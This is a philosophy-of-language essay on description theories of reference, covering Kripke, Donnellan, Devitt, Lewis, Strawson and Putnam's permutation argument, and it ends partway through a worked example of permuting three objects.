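Other description theorists face the same choice. Almost any speaker can supply "whoever people mean by 'Einstein'", because it takes no knowledge of Einstein, but this description relies on reference. "The physicist who published the special theory of relativity in 1905" does not, but many people who talk about Einstein couldn't supply it. Devitt's criticism leaves open the possibility that some description theory succeeds, because there might be a description that everyone has and doesn't mention reference.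 Several later philosophers have claimed to find one in the causal history of the name.

### The regress

Suppose a theorist has removed every circle and every borrowed name, leaving a description of the form "the F". On Bertrand Russell's analysis, "the F is G" is true if there is something that alone is F, and that thing is G. A description made from a general word such as "orator" therefore depends on which things the word applies to. This leads to a regress:

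1. A name refers to a thing because that thing alone satisfies "the F".
2. A thing satisfies "the F" only if the word "F" applies to it and to nothing else.
3. Something must make "F" apply to some things and not others.
4. If speakers achieve this by associating "F" with the description "thing that is G and H", something must also make "G" and "H" apply to the right things.
5. If each word gets its application only through descriptions made of other words, the explanation goes on for ever or returns to a word that still needs explaining.

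Devitt complains that description theories "pass the referential buck". His example of "tiger" and "striped" showed that such explanations can still be correct, though incomplete. A description theory could be right about "tiger", "Cicero" and nearly every other word, as long as it was wrong about a few. The regress rules out only a description theory that covers every word and explains them one at a time. Global descriptivists avoid this conclusion by interpreting all the words together.

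Hans Reichenbach's description theory of words like "I" and "now" explains many expressions but leaves one unexplained. He took "I" to mean "the person who utters this token", where a token is a particular utterance of a word. "Now" means "the time at which this token is uttered", and "this table" means the table the speaker points to while uttering the token. Devitt observes that Reichenbach has described the reference of all these expressions except "this token". Explaining "this token" as "the token I am uttering now" would be circular, because "I" and "now" were themselves explained using "this token".

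The regress would not embarrass every description theorist. Kripke remarks that some may have realised that descriptions need support from pointing or some basic kind of reference, and that Russell certainly did. Russell used descriptions to explain reference to people and things that we know only indirectly. For him, finding words that descriptions cannot explain would confirm that the theory also needs a basic kind of reference.

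### Conditions grasped without words

A description theorist may object that the regress confuses conditions with the words for them, since satisfaction needs only a thing and a condition. Raatikainen stresses that, on this theory, the meaning of a name was never a piece of language. A description like "the Greek philosopher who drank hemlock" expresses a combination of properties, and the referent must have those properties. Perhaps a speaker can have them in mind without further words, in which case the regress of words stops.

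This is a fair reply as far as words are concerned, since a child can presumably tell striped animals from plain ones before learning the word "striped". But Cicero uniquely satisfies countless conditions that nobody has ever thought of. For example, he may have been the only person to sneeze on a certain step of the Forum on a certain morning. For one condition to fix the reference of "Cicero" when the others do not, speakers must be related to it in a special way, and calling this relation "grasping" does not explain it.

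Perhaps grasping a property means having a thought about it. The theory then explains the aboutness of names in terms of the aboutness of thoughts, which it leaves unexplained, as Grice's account of language does. If the thinker picks out stripes as "the pattern that tigers have", the regress starts again in her thoughts.

Russell's answer was acquaintance, a direct relation between a mind and what it knows. He held that people are acquainted with themselves and their own sense data. Pepp notes that Russell and David Chalmers both think at least some properties enter thought without having to satisfy a condition. This would end the regress, but then something other than a description connects the mind to those properties, and descriptions extend the range of things it can think about. The theorist still has to say what acquaintance is, and defining it as whatever enables a person to think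 about stripes would be circular.

Grasping could instead be an ability, such as the ability to sort striped things from plain ones. This gives the description theorist a substantive proposal that doesn't mention reference, but then the thinker's responses to stripes, rather than a description, connect her to them. The theorist would also need to explain why the ability concerns stripes and not some other feature that usually accompanies them.

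Putnam warned that defining conditions are too easy to find if philosophers may invent any property they like. The word "lemon" would then have a defining condition, the property of being a lemon. Philosophers could likewise say that speakers fix the reference of "Cicero" by grasping the property of being Cicero, but this has the same fault as Pepp's condition of being identical to a particular object.

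Many conditions also involve particular things. A woman who thinks of a cat as the one in her garden has to think about herself, and a man who thinks of a noise as the one he is hearing now has to think about the present. Pepp argues that if such thoughts always depended on further conditions of the same kind, they would never get started. A description theorist might follow David Lewis and make a single exception for the thinker. On Lewis's view, all thought is in the first place about the thinker, so someone who thinks there is a cat in their garden is placing themselves among the people with a cat in their gardens. Descriptions could then pick out everything else. A description theory can hardly make fewer exceptions, but this one still requires thinkers to think about themselves without relying on a description.

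### Descriptions that mention causes

Causal descriptivists adopt their opponents' best idea. Lewis, Fred Kroon and Frank Jackson have all defended versions of the view that speakers associate a name such as "Einstein" with a description of this form:

the thing that stands in relation R to my current use of "Einstein".

Here R is whatever relation a successful causal theory would specify, such as being the person at the origin of the relevant chain of uses. Martha doesn't need to know any physics to use this description, and it doesn't matter if she has forgotten Joe. The description picks out the person at the beginning of the chain rather than any of the lenders. If this works, it gives everyone an identifying description without relying on reference, which Devitt thought Loar would struggle to do.

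Whether it succeeds depends on what R is. Bianchi points out that any utterance of a name lies at the end of many causal chains. One begins with the speaker, who is usually not the person named. In an example of Kripke's, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and remark that Jones is raking the leaves. Smith's appearance caused the remark, but "Jones" is not his name. A description that mentioned "the chain that determines what the name refers to" would pick out the right chain, but it would presuppose the reference it is meant to explain.

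A more careful version could describe the chain one link at a time:

- If a use of a name introduces it for a thing, that use refers to that thing.
- If a use of a name borrows from an earlier use, it refers to whatever the earlier use referred to.

The second rule mentions reference, but this is no more vicious than Martha's reliance on Joe and Harry. Each application of the rule moves one link back, and the mention of reference disappears when the chain reaches the introduction of the name. Kripke's condition included "ultimately" to allow for such cases. But the rules don't explain how somebody introduces the name for a particular thing, or what makes a later use of the name a case of borrowing. Kripke thinks a borrower must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, a causal chain connects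 her use to the emperor, but she isn't talking about him. Kripke admits that his picture takes this intention for granted. Causal descriptivism can therefore explain reference in terms of intentions, but it needs help to explain the intentions too.

It also needs a different account of how names begin. Raatikainen observes that nobody can name a ship "Titanic" by describing it as the thing to which "Titanic" refers, since the name does not refer to anything yet. A description of the origin of earlier uses fails too, because there are no earlier uses. The person naming the ship has to see it, point to it or describe it in some other way.

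Devitt and Kim Sterelny raised two further objections, which Raatikainen endorses. One is that ordinary speakers would need a complete and correct theory of reference, which even philosophers do not have. Bochner reports in *On Reference* that Bianchi thinks analysing our concept of reference leads to circularity, and that philosophers should investigate the relation as something in the world. This strengthens the objection, because if R has to be discovered, it is odd to suppose that every child who says "Einstein" already has a description of it.

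The other objection is that the description is redundant. If the causal descriptivist is right, Einstein stands in relation R to Martha's use of his name. The causal theorist holds that this relation is enough to make the name refer to him, so Martha's thought that he stands in R adds nothing.

A causal descriptivist might answer that people could have used names differently. A community might, for example, pass a dead person's name to her eldest child. When the first Ada dies, "Ada" begins to refer to her daughter, although the chain of uses still leads back to the naming of the mother. Something about these speakers must explain why the ordinary chain does not determine reference for them, and their understanding of their custom seems a good candidate. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of redundancy, but the custom itself may be enough. If people correct one another for using "Ada"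 for the mother, and newcomers learn to do the same, the name can pass to the daughter even if no speaker could describe the relation that connects her to it.

### Implicit knowledge of the condition

Robert Nozick suggested to Kripke a simple argument that some description must always be available. Suppose that philosophers discover a true theory of the following form, where C is a condition that doesn't mention reference:

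A name n refers to x if and only if C(n, x).

The referent of n is then the only thing that meets the condition, so it uniquely satisfies the description "the thing x such that C(n, x)". A complete alternative to the description theory would therefore supply the description its defenders need. Kripke accepts this reasoning but doubts that there is a theory of this form, since he does not claim to have eliminated the notion of reference himself. He calls the result a "trivial fulfillment" of the description theory. Raatikainen quotes him as saying that such a description would hardly occur to someone asked "Who is Napoleon?"

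Nozick's argument shows that the referent meets C, but not that speakers have C in mind. Jackson and Chalmers can supply the missing step. Suppose someone has few beliefs about Einstein, most of them false. If we told her everything about who did what and how the name had reached her, she could still tell us whom she had been talking about. Jackson and Chalmers infer that she already associates the name with a condition, which guides her answers even though she can't state it. Similarly, people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Kripke's own method lends this some support, because he relies on his audience to judge whom the speakers in his examples are referring to.

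The proposal deals quite well with the complaint that ordinary people have no theory of reference. Pepp adds that it can survive even if nobody manages to state the condition C without using the word "refer". But she distinguishes two claims that it might support. The first is that a name's referring to a thing is the same as the thing's meeting C. The second is that speakers' grasp of C helps to make the name refer to the thing. A defender could establish the first claim without the second, but the first can't explain reference on its own, because if referring and meeting C are the same, neither can make the other happen.

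Pepp proposes an analogous theory of photographs to show that knowledge of a condition need not have any such role. On this theory, a photograph is of whatever satisfies a condition that the photographer associates with it. The theory has obvious counterexamples. A photographer might believe that she has photographed the tallest person in Sweden when she has really photographed his twin, who is a centimetre shorter. The photograph is of the twin. A defender of the theory could reply that the photographer would agree if she knew all the facts, so she must have implicitly associated the picture with a condition that the twin meets.

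The photograph is of the twin because he was standing in front of the camera, and it would have been of him even if the photographer had held some absurd theory of photography. The defender might be right that photographers know what it takes for a photograph to be of someone, but that knowledge doesn't make this photograph one of the twin. Pepp concludes that defenders of the description theory need a reason to think names are different.

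They do have part of a reason. Attitudes matter to names in a way that they do not matter to photographs. The emperor's name became the name of a pet aardvark because the owner decided to use it that way. The police made "Jack the Ripper" refer to the murderer by adopting a description, and Pepp accepts that descriptions can work like this. But when someone learns a name from other people, the only attitude she seems to need is an intention to keep using it as they do. A five-year-old can have that intention long before she can give sensible answers about impostors and stolen proofs.

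A description theorist could treat the child's intention as a description, "whoever they mean by this name". Her attitude would then help make the name refer, but Martha used the same description to borrow reference from Joe, and it works only if somebody else has another way to refer to the person. The fuller condition C avoids this problem because it doesn't mention anyone else's reference. To grasp C, though, the child would need thoughts about names, uses and causes. If grasping C is supposed to connect "Einstein" to Einstein, something else must connect those thoughts to names, uses and causes.

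Devitt's treatment of "now" suggests a simpler way to understand what speakers know. He holds that the word refers to the time of an utterance because a rule assigns it that time, not because speakers associate it with the description "the time of this utterance". Fluent speakers know the rule and would correctly answer a description theorist's questions about examples. Their answers would be evidence of what the rule is, but they would not show that each speaker makes "now" refer to a time by thinking of that time under a description.

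## Satisfying a description and being the thing referred to

We can test the description theory without considering circularity or regress. We look for something that satisfies the description speakers associate with a name but isn't what they use the name to refer to, or for something they do refer to that doesn't satisfy the description.

### Gödel, Schmidt and Feynman

The only thing many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that this is false. In his story, a man called Schmidt did the work, but his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and everyone credited Gödel with the proof.

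If the description theory is right, people who associate "Gödel" only with "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" have been talking about Schmidt. When they say "Gödel worked in Princeton", they are claiming that Schmidt worked there. Kripke disagrees. He thinks they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him, so Schmidt satisfies their description although they have never referred to Schmidt.

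Real mistakes of this kind are common. Kripke mentions people who believe that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, and Pepp agrees that these people still refer to Einstein. Telling them that he didn't invent it corrects their belief about him, rather than revealing that they have been talking about somebody else.

Kripke allows that a speaker could use "Gödel" to refer to Schmidt. A logician would do so if she announced that by "Gödel" she would mean whoever proved the theorem, and then stuck to this. She associates the same description with the name as everyone else does, and the same man satisfies it. But she uses the description to determine whom she is talking about, while other people use it to say something about a man they are already talking about.

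In *Thought by Description*, McKinsey (2009) denies that such stories refute the description theory, because Gödel might satisfy another description that the speakers associate with his name, such as "the man our textbook calls 'Gödel'". That description, however, relies on the textbook's author to refer to him. Even so, Schmidt isn't the person the speakers call "Gödel", although he alone proved the theorem and they believe that exactly one person did.

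The speaker who knows only that Richard Feynman is a physicist presents the opposite problem. Thousands of other people are physicists too, so he doesn't uniquely satisfy her description. Suppose she has also heard of Murray Gell-Mann and knows only that he is a physicist. If these descriptions determined what the names refer to, "Feynman" and "Gell-Mann" could not refer to different people. Yet when she asks whether Feynman ever met Gell-Mann, she is asking about two men, and a historian can tell her that they were colleagues. Her belief that each is a physicist doesn't distinguish them, though she may have other beliefs that do, such as beliefs about where she heard each name.

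### Donnellan's two uses of descriptions

Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, argued that whether "the man drinking a martini" must refer to a man drinking a martini, if it refers to anyone, depends on how the speaker uses it. One might expect this requirement to hold for every use, even if names are a special case, because a description states its condition openly.

A woman at a party sees an interesting-looking man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains only water, but she has still asked about that man, and a friend who knows him can answer her. Meanwhile, a man in the kitchen, whom she has never seen, is drinking the only martini in the house. He satisfies her description, but she wasn't asking about him.

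Donnellan contrasts her with the chairman of the local Teetotalers Union, who has just heard that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party. The chairman asks the same question, but has no particular person in mind. If the report is false, his question isn't about anyone and has no straightforward answer.

The chairman uses the description attributively, to ask about whoever satisfies it. The woman uses it referentially, to get her friend to pick out a particular man, and she could have used a name or pointed at him instead.

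The distinction also affects what people can complain about. Suppose detectives find Smith's body and, appalled by the violence, say, "Smith's murderer is insane." If Smith in fact killed himself, they have not called anyone insane. But if spectators at the trial of a man called Jones use the same sentence to comment on his strange behaviour in court, they have called Jones insane even if Smith killed himself. Donnellan thinks Jones could accuse them of saying something false about him, and that they could not defend themselves by pointing out that he wasn't the murderer.

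Russell said that a description denotes the one thing that satisfies it, if there is such a thing. Donnellan concludes that referring is different from denoting in this sense.

### What the speaker means and what the words mean

Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, replied that Donnellan's cases don't show that descriptions refer to things that fail to satisfy them. He relied on Grice's distinction between what speakers mean and what their words mean. In an example from the notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, someone who says "the police are around the corner" may mean that he and his companion should leave at once, but "let's leave" is not another meaning of the sentence.

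The same distinction applies to reference. The semantic referent of an expression is what the expression itself refers to. The speaker's referent, according to Kripke's tentative definition, is the thing the speaker wants to talk about on a particular occasion and believes to be the semantic referent. If we add the man in the kitchen to Donnellan's party example, he is the semantic referent of "the man drinking a martini", while the speaker's referent is the man with the water.

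Kripke supports this treatment by showing that people make similar mistakes with names. The two people who see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and say that Jones is raking the leaves are, in a sense, talking about Smith, but it would be odd to conclude that "Jones" has briefly become a name for Smith. If we can explain their remark without giving the name a new referent, we can explain the question at the party without giving "the" a new meaning.

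Devitt thinks "the" is ambiguous, with one meaning for each of the two uses Donnellan distinguished, but Bach (2007), in *Referentially Used Descriptions*, argues that a single meaning is enough. They agree that most descriptions in conversation are incomplete, as when someone asks for "the book" although there are millions of books. On Bach's account, "the" signals that the speaker has one particular thing in mind, and the hearer has to work out which. The hearer can often do this even if the description is false of the thing, because he can tell what the speaker believes about it.

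Kripke's reply is persuasive when applied to words. It lets us say that the woman chose the wrong words without denying that she asked about the man in front of her. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, objects that hearers care only about what speakers refer to, so the notion of semantic reference has no use in conversation. But the woman's friend might well answer, "That's Ben, but he's drinking water," which answers her question and also corrects her description.

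However, Kripke's definition doesn't explain what makes Ben the speaker's referent. It relies on the woman wanting to talk about Ben and believing that he is drinking a martini, and both attitudes are already about him. The definition also isn't quite right, because, as Donnellan observes, speakers can refer to someone with a description they believe to be false. A visitor who thinks the man on the throne is a usurper may still ask a guard whether the king is in.

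A description theorist could say that Ben satisfies a description in the woman's thoughts, such as "the man I am looking at". She would probably use that description instead if she learned about the water. The martini example therefore shows that a person can be the subject of a question without satisfying the words in it. It doesn't settle whether he must satisfy some condition that the speaker has in mind, or whether satisfying such a condition would be enough.

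### Knowledge by description

Russell thought that we can know about most things through descriptions they satisfy. On his view, I know a thing by description if I know that exactly one thing satisfies a certain description but have no more direct relation to that thing. Salmon stresses in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* how much of our knowledge depends on this, because Russell thought we are acquainted with only a few things, which don't include other people or physical objects.

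But such knowledge doesn't seem to be directly about the things themselves, because on Russell's analysis "the F is G" doesn't name whatever is F. *Singular Representation* (Openshaw 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is watching a cat called Leonard and thinks, "He is hungry." Her thought is about Leonard in particular. If she wonders about the first cat born at sea, some cat may satisfy her description, but she could have had the same thought if that cat had never existed.

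Pepp asks what makes it the case that someone is thinking about a particular thing, and accepts two kinds of answer. In what Pepp calls a satisfactional ground, the thing uniquely satisfies a condition and the thinker believes that exactly one thing satisfies it. A non-satisfactional ground is anything else that makes it the case, perhaps seeing or remembering the thing. The same thought can have both, as when a woman watches a cat and also believes, correctly, that it is the only one in her garden.

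On this view, a woman who knows that all living humans have exactly one most recent common ancestor can think about that person, and may believe that they had a hard life in the Upper Palaeolithic. People also say they are thinking about a colleague's doctor whom they have never met, or about the prize behind a closed door. Pepp doubts that anything except satisfying a description could make these the subjects of their thoughts.

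### The shortest spy

The strongest evidence against satisfactional grounds is a simple argument that McKinsey traces to Robert Sleigh, who used the example of the oldest spy in 1967. David Kaplan's later version, about the shortest spy, is better known.

Tom knows that there are spies and assumes that no two of them are exactly the same height. He works out that one spy is shorter than all the others, and so he knows that the shortest spy is a spy. Suppose that the shortest spy is his neighbour Greta, who he thinks sells insurance. Now consider this principle:

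If a person knows that the F is G, and y is the F, then that person knows of y that y is G.

It follows that Tom knows of Greta that she is a spy. This is absurd, since he could do the same reasoning without investigating anything or having heard of Greta. Quine had assumed a principle of this kind for beliefs and gave it up when he saw the example.

McKinsey adds a case in which the principle also attributes a bizarre belief to someone. In 2003 Jones became convinced that the winner of the 2004 American presidential election would be the Democratic candidate, whoever that turned out to be. George W. Bush won. The principle implies that Jones believed of Bush that he would be the Democratic candidate, although Jones knew that Bush was a Republican.

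These examples refute the principle, but someone who accepts satisfactional grounds could reply that Tom is thinking about Greta in a thin sense, too thin for him to count as knowing that Greta is a spy. Pepp admits that thoughts of this kind are easy to have. Anyone who believes that there is a tallest human, a second tallest and so on can think about all of them in this way. If we accept this sense, we learn very little about Tom from being told that he is thinking about Greta.

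Kaplan concluded that Tom needs a closer relation to Greta, involving a causal link between her and his way of thinking of her. McKinsey objects that people think about numbers, which have no effects, and about things that don't exist yet. In an example from Ernest Sosa, a couple still looking at the plans for a house may hope it will please them.

Simon Blackburn, whom McKinsey also cites, described a wife who discovers that her husband treasures a handkerchief with his mistress's lipstick on it. She swaps it for a clean but otherwise identical one, and later says, "He expected it to have lipstick marks on it!" Her "it" apparently refers to the new handkerchief, although that handkerchief played no part in producing his expectation.

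The handkerchief example is weaker than the one about the house, because people are careless when they report what others think. Salmon discusses Kaplan's example of someone who says, "John says that the lying S.O.B. who took my car is honest." John called a man honest, and the reporter substituted an angrier description of him. The wife may likewise have used "it" for the handkerchief in front of her when her husband was thinking of the old one.

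McKinsey thinks Tom's mistake is to have only a general thought, that exactly one thing is a spy and shorter than all other spies. To think about Greta in particular, Tom would have to refer to her in his mind, which McKinsey thinks he could do on the basis of the description. McKinsey compares this with Kripke's example of Leverrier naming Neptune. But it seems Tom could decide to call the shortest spy "Shorty". If that let him think about Greta, he could presumably conclude that Shorty is a spy, and it would be hard to see why this new knowledge was worth more than the old.

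Neptune was already affecting the observations that led Leverrier to look for it, so it is not an ideal test of whether a description alone is enough for reference. A better test would use something that has had no effect on the thinker.

### The first child born in the twenty-second century

Kaplan introduced the name "Newman 1" for the first child who will be born in the twenty-second century. He once argued that introducing the name is enough to let us think about that child in particular, though Moldovan notes in *Singular Thought* that Kaplan later took a more moderate position. Pepp quotes Kent Bach's reply that "giving it a name doesn't help." Bach thinks nothing connects us to the child in the right way, so our thought has a general content, just as if we had kept using the description.

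Salmon points out that if the child's parents call their newborn "Newman 1", they will be talking about a baby they can see and hold, whereas we can use the name only for whoever turns out to be first. The contrast resembles the one between the woman at the party and the chairman. Salmon thinks Kripke's reply to Donnellan needed a contrast like this, because the example of the man raking leaves shows only that people can apply a name mistakenly, not that a name can also have an attributive use.

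The difficulty seems to remain even once the child exists. Kaplan later changed the example to the first child born in the twenty-first century, who is now in their mid-twenties, if still alive. Most of us still seem no closer to thinking about this person. Their dentist can do so easily, without knowing that they were the first child of the century, because the dentist has met them, unlike people who know only the description.

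Moldovan argues that philosophers often confuse two questions about such thoughts, whether the thinker is aiming at an object and whether the thinker hits it. Encouraged by his success with Neptune, Le Verrier described and named another planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. He may have aimed at a planet in the same way both times, but he could hit only Neptune. Someone who opens a mental file for Newman 1 and stores beliefs in it may likewise be aiming at a particular person. This could explain why naming the child makes our thoughts feel more particular, but it doesn't settle whether those thoughts refer to the child.

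### One relation or two

Bach accepts that people speak of "thinking about" Newman 1, but doesn't regard this as real thought about a particular person. Bach's *Referentially Used Descriptions* gives a similar example. If Ada is thinking about something and won't tell you what it is, you can still describe it as "the thing Ada has in mind", and exactly one thing may satisfy that description. If satisfying your description were enough to make it the thing you're thinking about, you could think about anything anyone had in mind just by describing it this way, and Bach objects that "thinking of an object is not that easy."

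Joseph Almog also distinguishes sharply between referring to something and merely denoting it. Pepp compares this position to chemists' discovery that people had used the word "jade" for two different minerals. Perhaps "thinking about" likewise covers two relations, one between Tom and whoever happens to be the shortest spy, and the other between Alice and the cat she is watching.

Pepp has some sympathy with this view and doesn't try to refute it. She assumes that satisfaction can be enough because ordinary speech seems to allow it, but such speech proves little, as "John says that the lying S.O.B. who took my car is honest" shows. The case for two relations is rather better, because changes in the facts affect them differently. If Greta had been taller and somebody else had been the shortest spy, Tom's thought would have been about that other person, without any change in Tom. If Leonard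 had just been fed, Alice's thought that he is hungry would have been false, but it would still have been about Leonard.

We can call both relations "thinking about" if we keep them distinct, but the difference matters a great deal for the description theory. If Bach and Almog are right, finding a description that a thing uniquely satisfies does not explain how anyone thinks about that thing. If Pepp's assumption is right, finding such a description does explain this, but many of the descriptions people actually use work only because the thinker can think about something else in another way.

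### Why descriptions need an anchor

"The cat in my garden" is such a description. There are many cats in gardens, and the word "my" specifies which garden is meant. Philosophers use "anchor" for whatever ties a description to particular things in this way. "The man over there" is anchored to a place, and "the noise that has just stopped" to a time.

P. F. Strawson showed in 1959 why these words might not be just shortcuts for longer descriptions. The woman could replace "my garden" with a description of the garden's shape, its flowers, the town around it and the history of the country. But somewhere else in the universe there might be a region exactly like ours, with a garden that fits the same description. Openshaw illustrates the idea with a spherical universe in which each half perfectly mirrors the other.

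Suppose that Leonard has a duplicate in the other half, called Leonard*. For any condition F that doesn't mention a particular person, place, time or thing:

Leonard satisfies F if and only if Leonard* satisfies F.

So no condition of this kind can be true of Leonard alone. Adding detail doesn't help, because Leonard*'s garden has the same flowers and lies in a town with the same history. If Alice could think about things only through such conditions, she couldn't think about Leonard. But she plainly could think about him. She could see him, feed him and worry about his weight, and nothing in the other half of the universe would make her worry about Leonard* instead.

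A description theorist could accept that descriptions would fail in a mirrored universe but reply that ours probably isn't mirrored. Alice's ability to think about her cat would then depend on what exists billions of light years away. The reply also leaves unexplained how she would think about Leonard in the mirrored universe. Whatever makes it possible there, such as seeing him, is presumably present in our universe too. Pepp finds this pattern of argument in Kripke, who starts with cases in which a description can't determine the reference and asks what does. He then infers that the same thing determines reference in ordinary cases, even if a suitable description is available too.

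Strawson's own solution was to add "around here". Alice can't be sure that Leonard is the only cat of his kind in the universe, but she can know that he is the only one nearby. Strawson concluded that when we identify things by description, the description must ultimately include a demonstrative expression such as "here" or "this". His conclusion is especially significant because he himself thought that a cluster of descriptions determines what a name refers to.

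"Around here" might not be enough if history also repeated itself, with an exact copy of Alice's life every trillion years. She would then need "now" as well. But David Lewis's view suggests that a single anchor is enough for every kind of repetition.

### Whether the self is the only anchor

On Lewis's view, a woman who thinks that there is exactly one cat in her garden is placing herself in the class of things whose gardens contain exactly one cat. If we call her t, the cat she thinks about is the unique x such that:

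x is a cat in t's garden.

Her duplicate, t*, places herself in the same class. But t and t* have different gardens, so different cats satisfy the two conditions. Lewis's proposal therefore passes Strawson's test with a single anchor. It can also handle repetition in time, because Lewis took the subject of a belief to be a brief stage of a person's life. "Now" is then the time of the stage doing the thinking.

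The proposal explains the anchor without using another description. On Lewis's view, the woman thinks about herself simply because she is the one doing the thinking. If she had to identify herself as, say, the only woman in a certain street, she would be no better off than before, since t* lives in an exactly similar street. Pepp notes that Lewis's claim is a theoretical one about the nature of thought, not common sense, so it needs support of its own.

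Openshaw argues that the duplicate region shows only that the truth of some thoughts must depend on how things are in the thinker's own region and not in its duplicate. This could be so without any part of the thought standing for the thinker or the region, so the duplicate region does not even show that thinkers need to think about themselves. An animal might have a single warning call, which is correct if there is a snake nearby. No part of the call means "here" or "near me", but a snake near the animal's duplicate would not make the call correct, because a call is judged by what is near the caller.

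The anchor can therefore be a fact about where a creature is, which the creature need not pick out in thought. This removes one threat of regress, but it does not give the animal a way to think about any particular snake. Openshaw argues that a system of purely general thoughts could be tied to one region in this way, and someone like Bach would say that such thoughts are about nothing in particular.

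Pepp raises a different kind of problem for the claim that the self is the only anchor. A woman sees a black cat in front of her but wrongly believes she is hallucinating. She thinks it looks fuzzy and rather sweet, and that it doesn't exist. Pepp holds that she is thinking about the real cat. Yet the woman doesn't believe that anything satisfies "the black cat in front of me", or that any cat is causing her experience in the normal way. She may believe that something, such as a fever, is causing it, but many things contribute to an experience, so "something that is causing this" does not single out the cat.

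Feynman can replace the cat in the example. A student might learn a lot about him in a physics class but be convinced that he was a fictional character. Pepp thinks that this student still refers to Feynman, despite not believing that anyone satisfies the relevant descriptions.

A follower of Lewis might drop the requirement that the thinker believe that something satisfies the condition, and require only that she have the condition in mind. But this makes thought about particular things much too easy. A novelist might invent a one-eared lighthouse keeper who breeds canaries, and by coincidence exactly one such man might exist, on an island she has never heard of. She had the condition in mind and he alone satisfies it, but her novel isn't about him.

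Pepp sees no reason why the woman's belief that the cat doesn't exist should stop her from thinking about it. If a friend came in and stroked the cat, the woman would realise that she had been wrong about it, and it would be strange to tell her that she had only just started thinking about it.

Her eyes connect her to the cat whether or not she trusts them, and eyes presumably do the same for people who don't doubt what they see. Anyone who says that the self is the only anchor has to explain why this connection isn't an anchor too. Lewis can answer that thinking guarantees only that there is a thinker for the thought to be about. Russell's followers, who appeal to our direct awareness of ourselves and our experiences, have a harder task because they must also show that we are never directly aware of a cat.

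## Describing all the words at once, and adding a constraint on reference

If there had been only one denunciation in history, Ben could have identified Cicero and Catiline together, but only by taking the word "denounced" for granted. Global descriptivists don't want to take any word for granted, so they treat the whole vocabulary as unknown. If this works, the regress of descriptions never starts, because all the words get their references at once.

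### Adding new words to old ones

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, begins with local descriptivism, a more modest view that explains how people add words to a language whose other words already refer. Like Kripke, he uses the example of Jack the Ripper. A detective who says that Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other is partly guessing that one person did all these things, and partly stipulating what the name will refer to.

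He can also introduce several names together. Suppose he thinks that a couple committed the murders, and calls them Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher. Jack, he says, killed the victims, Jill wrote letters to the police, and the two were married. Replacing the new names with variables gives:

x killed the victims, y wrote the letters, and x was married to y.

If exactly one pair of people fits, "Jack" refers to one of them and "Jill" to the other. We can write any theory of this kind as T(t₁, …, tₙ; o₁, …, oₘ), where each t is a new word and each o is an old one. Replacing the new words with variables then gives:

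There are x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ; o₁, …, oₘ).

Each new word refers to whatever takes its place, which is a single thing for a name and a set of things for a predicate.

Lewis allows an imperfect fit. If nobody did everything the detective describes, "Jack the Ripper" can refer to whoever comes closest, and if two people come equally close, it refers equally to both. The description can also mention the speaker, or a causal link between a word and a thing. Lewis thinks that with these refinements the description theory survives the usual objections and is a substantial part of the truth about reference.

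But the detective needed the words "killed", "wrote" and "married". Lewis calls local descriptivism "disappointingly modest" because it explains only how to get more reference when we already have some.

### Leaving no old words

Global descriptivism applies the detective's method to the entire vocabulary. We take everything we believe about the world and replace every word with a variable, except perhaps logical words such as "not", "and" and "every":

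There are x₁, …, xₖ such that T(x₁, …, xₖ).

Our words then refer to whatever makes this true. Lewis remarks that Putnam exempts the logical words without explaining why they are special or how they got their meanings. Exempting them is already an exception to the claim that no word comes first.

A more serious problem is that replacing the old words removes the theory's connection to particular things. Once we replace "killed" and "married" as well as the names, all that remains of the detective's theory is that some things stand in some relations to one another, in a certain pattern.

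Half a century earlier, the mathematician Max Newman had explained why such a claim is nearly empty. His paper *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman 1928) replied to Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Two groups of things have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of one group always correspond to related members of the other. In one of Newman's examples, there are four people: A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A, but the other two pairs have never met. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between acquaintances, we get a ring.

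Four teaspoons in a drawer have this structure too. We can number them from 1 to 4 and consider the relation that holds between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1, but between no other pair. This relation would not normally interest anyone, but it exists by Russell's own definition, which counts any set of pairs as a relation. So if someone tells us only that some relation arranges four things in a ring, we learn nothing about them except that there are four. Newman concluded that if Russell was right, we could know only how many things the external world contains and what follows from the fact that it exists.

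Russell could say which relation he had in mind, and Newman thought it was the one Russell called "causal continuity". But if this is only a name for whatever relation gives the world its structure, it adds no information. If Russell knew anything more about the relation, he knew something besides structure. The statement that four people form a ring of acquaintances is informative because "acquaintance" already refers to a particular relation, but a global descriptivist can't assume that any word already refers.

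### Permuting three objects

Putnam applied a similar argument to reference in the late 1970s. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, describe the simple construction behind it. We start with an interpretation that makes all the right sentences true, then shuffle the things the names refer to and adjust the predicates to match.

Suppose a language has the names "Ada", "Ben" and "Etna" and the predicate "sleeps", and that Ada, Ben and Etna are the only things in the world. Ada is asleep, Ben is awake, and Etna is a volcano. If the language can also express identity, as in "Ada is not Ben", exactly six interpretations make the right sentences true:

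| | "Ada" refers to | "Ben" refers to | "Etna" refers to | "sleeps" applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | Ben | Etna | Ada |
| 2 | Ada | Etna | Ben | Ada |
| 3 | Ben | Ada | Etna | Ben |
| 4 | Ben | Etna | Ada | Ben |
| 5 | Etna | Ada | Ben | Etna |
| 6 | Etna | Ben | Ada | Etna |

Interpretation 1 is the ordinary one. On interpretation 4, "Ada sleeps" is still true, because "Ada" refers to Ben and "sleeps" applies to Ben. "Ben sleeps" is false, because "Ben" refers to Etna and "sleeps" doesn't apply to Etna. "Etna sleeps" is false too, because "Etna" refers to Ada and "sleeps" no longer applies to her, although she is asleep. "Something sleeps" remains true and "everything sleeps" false.
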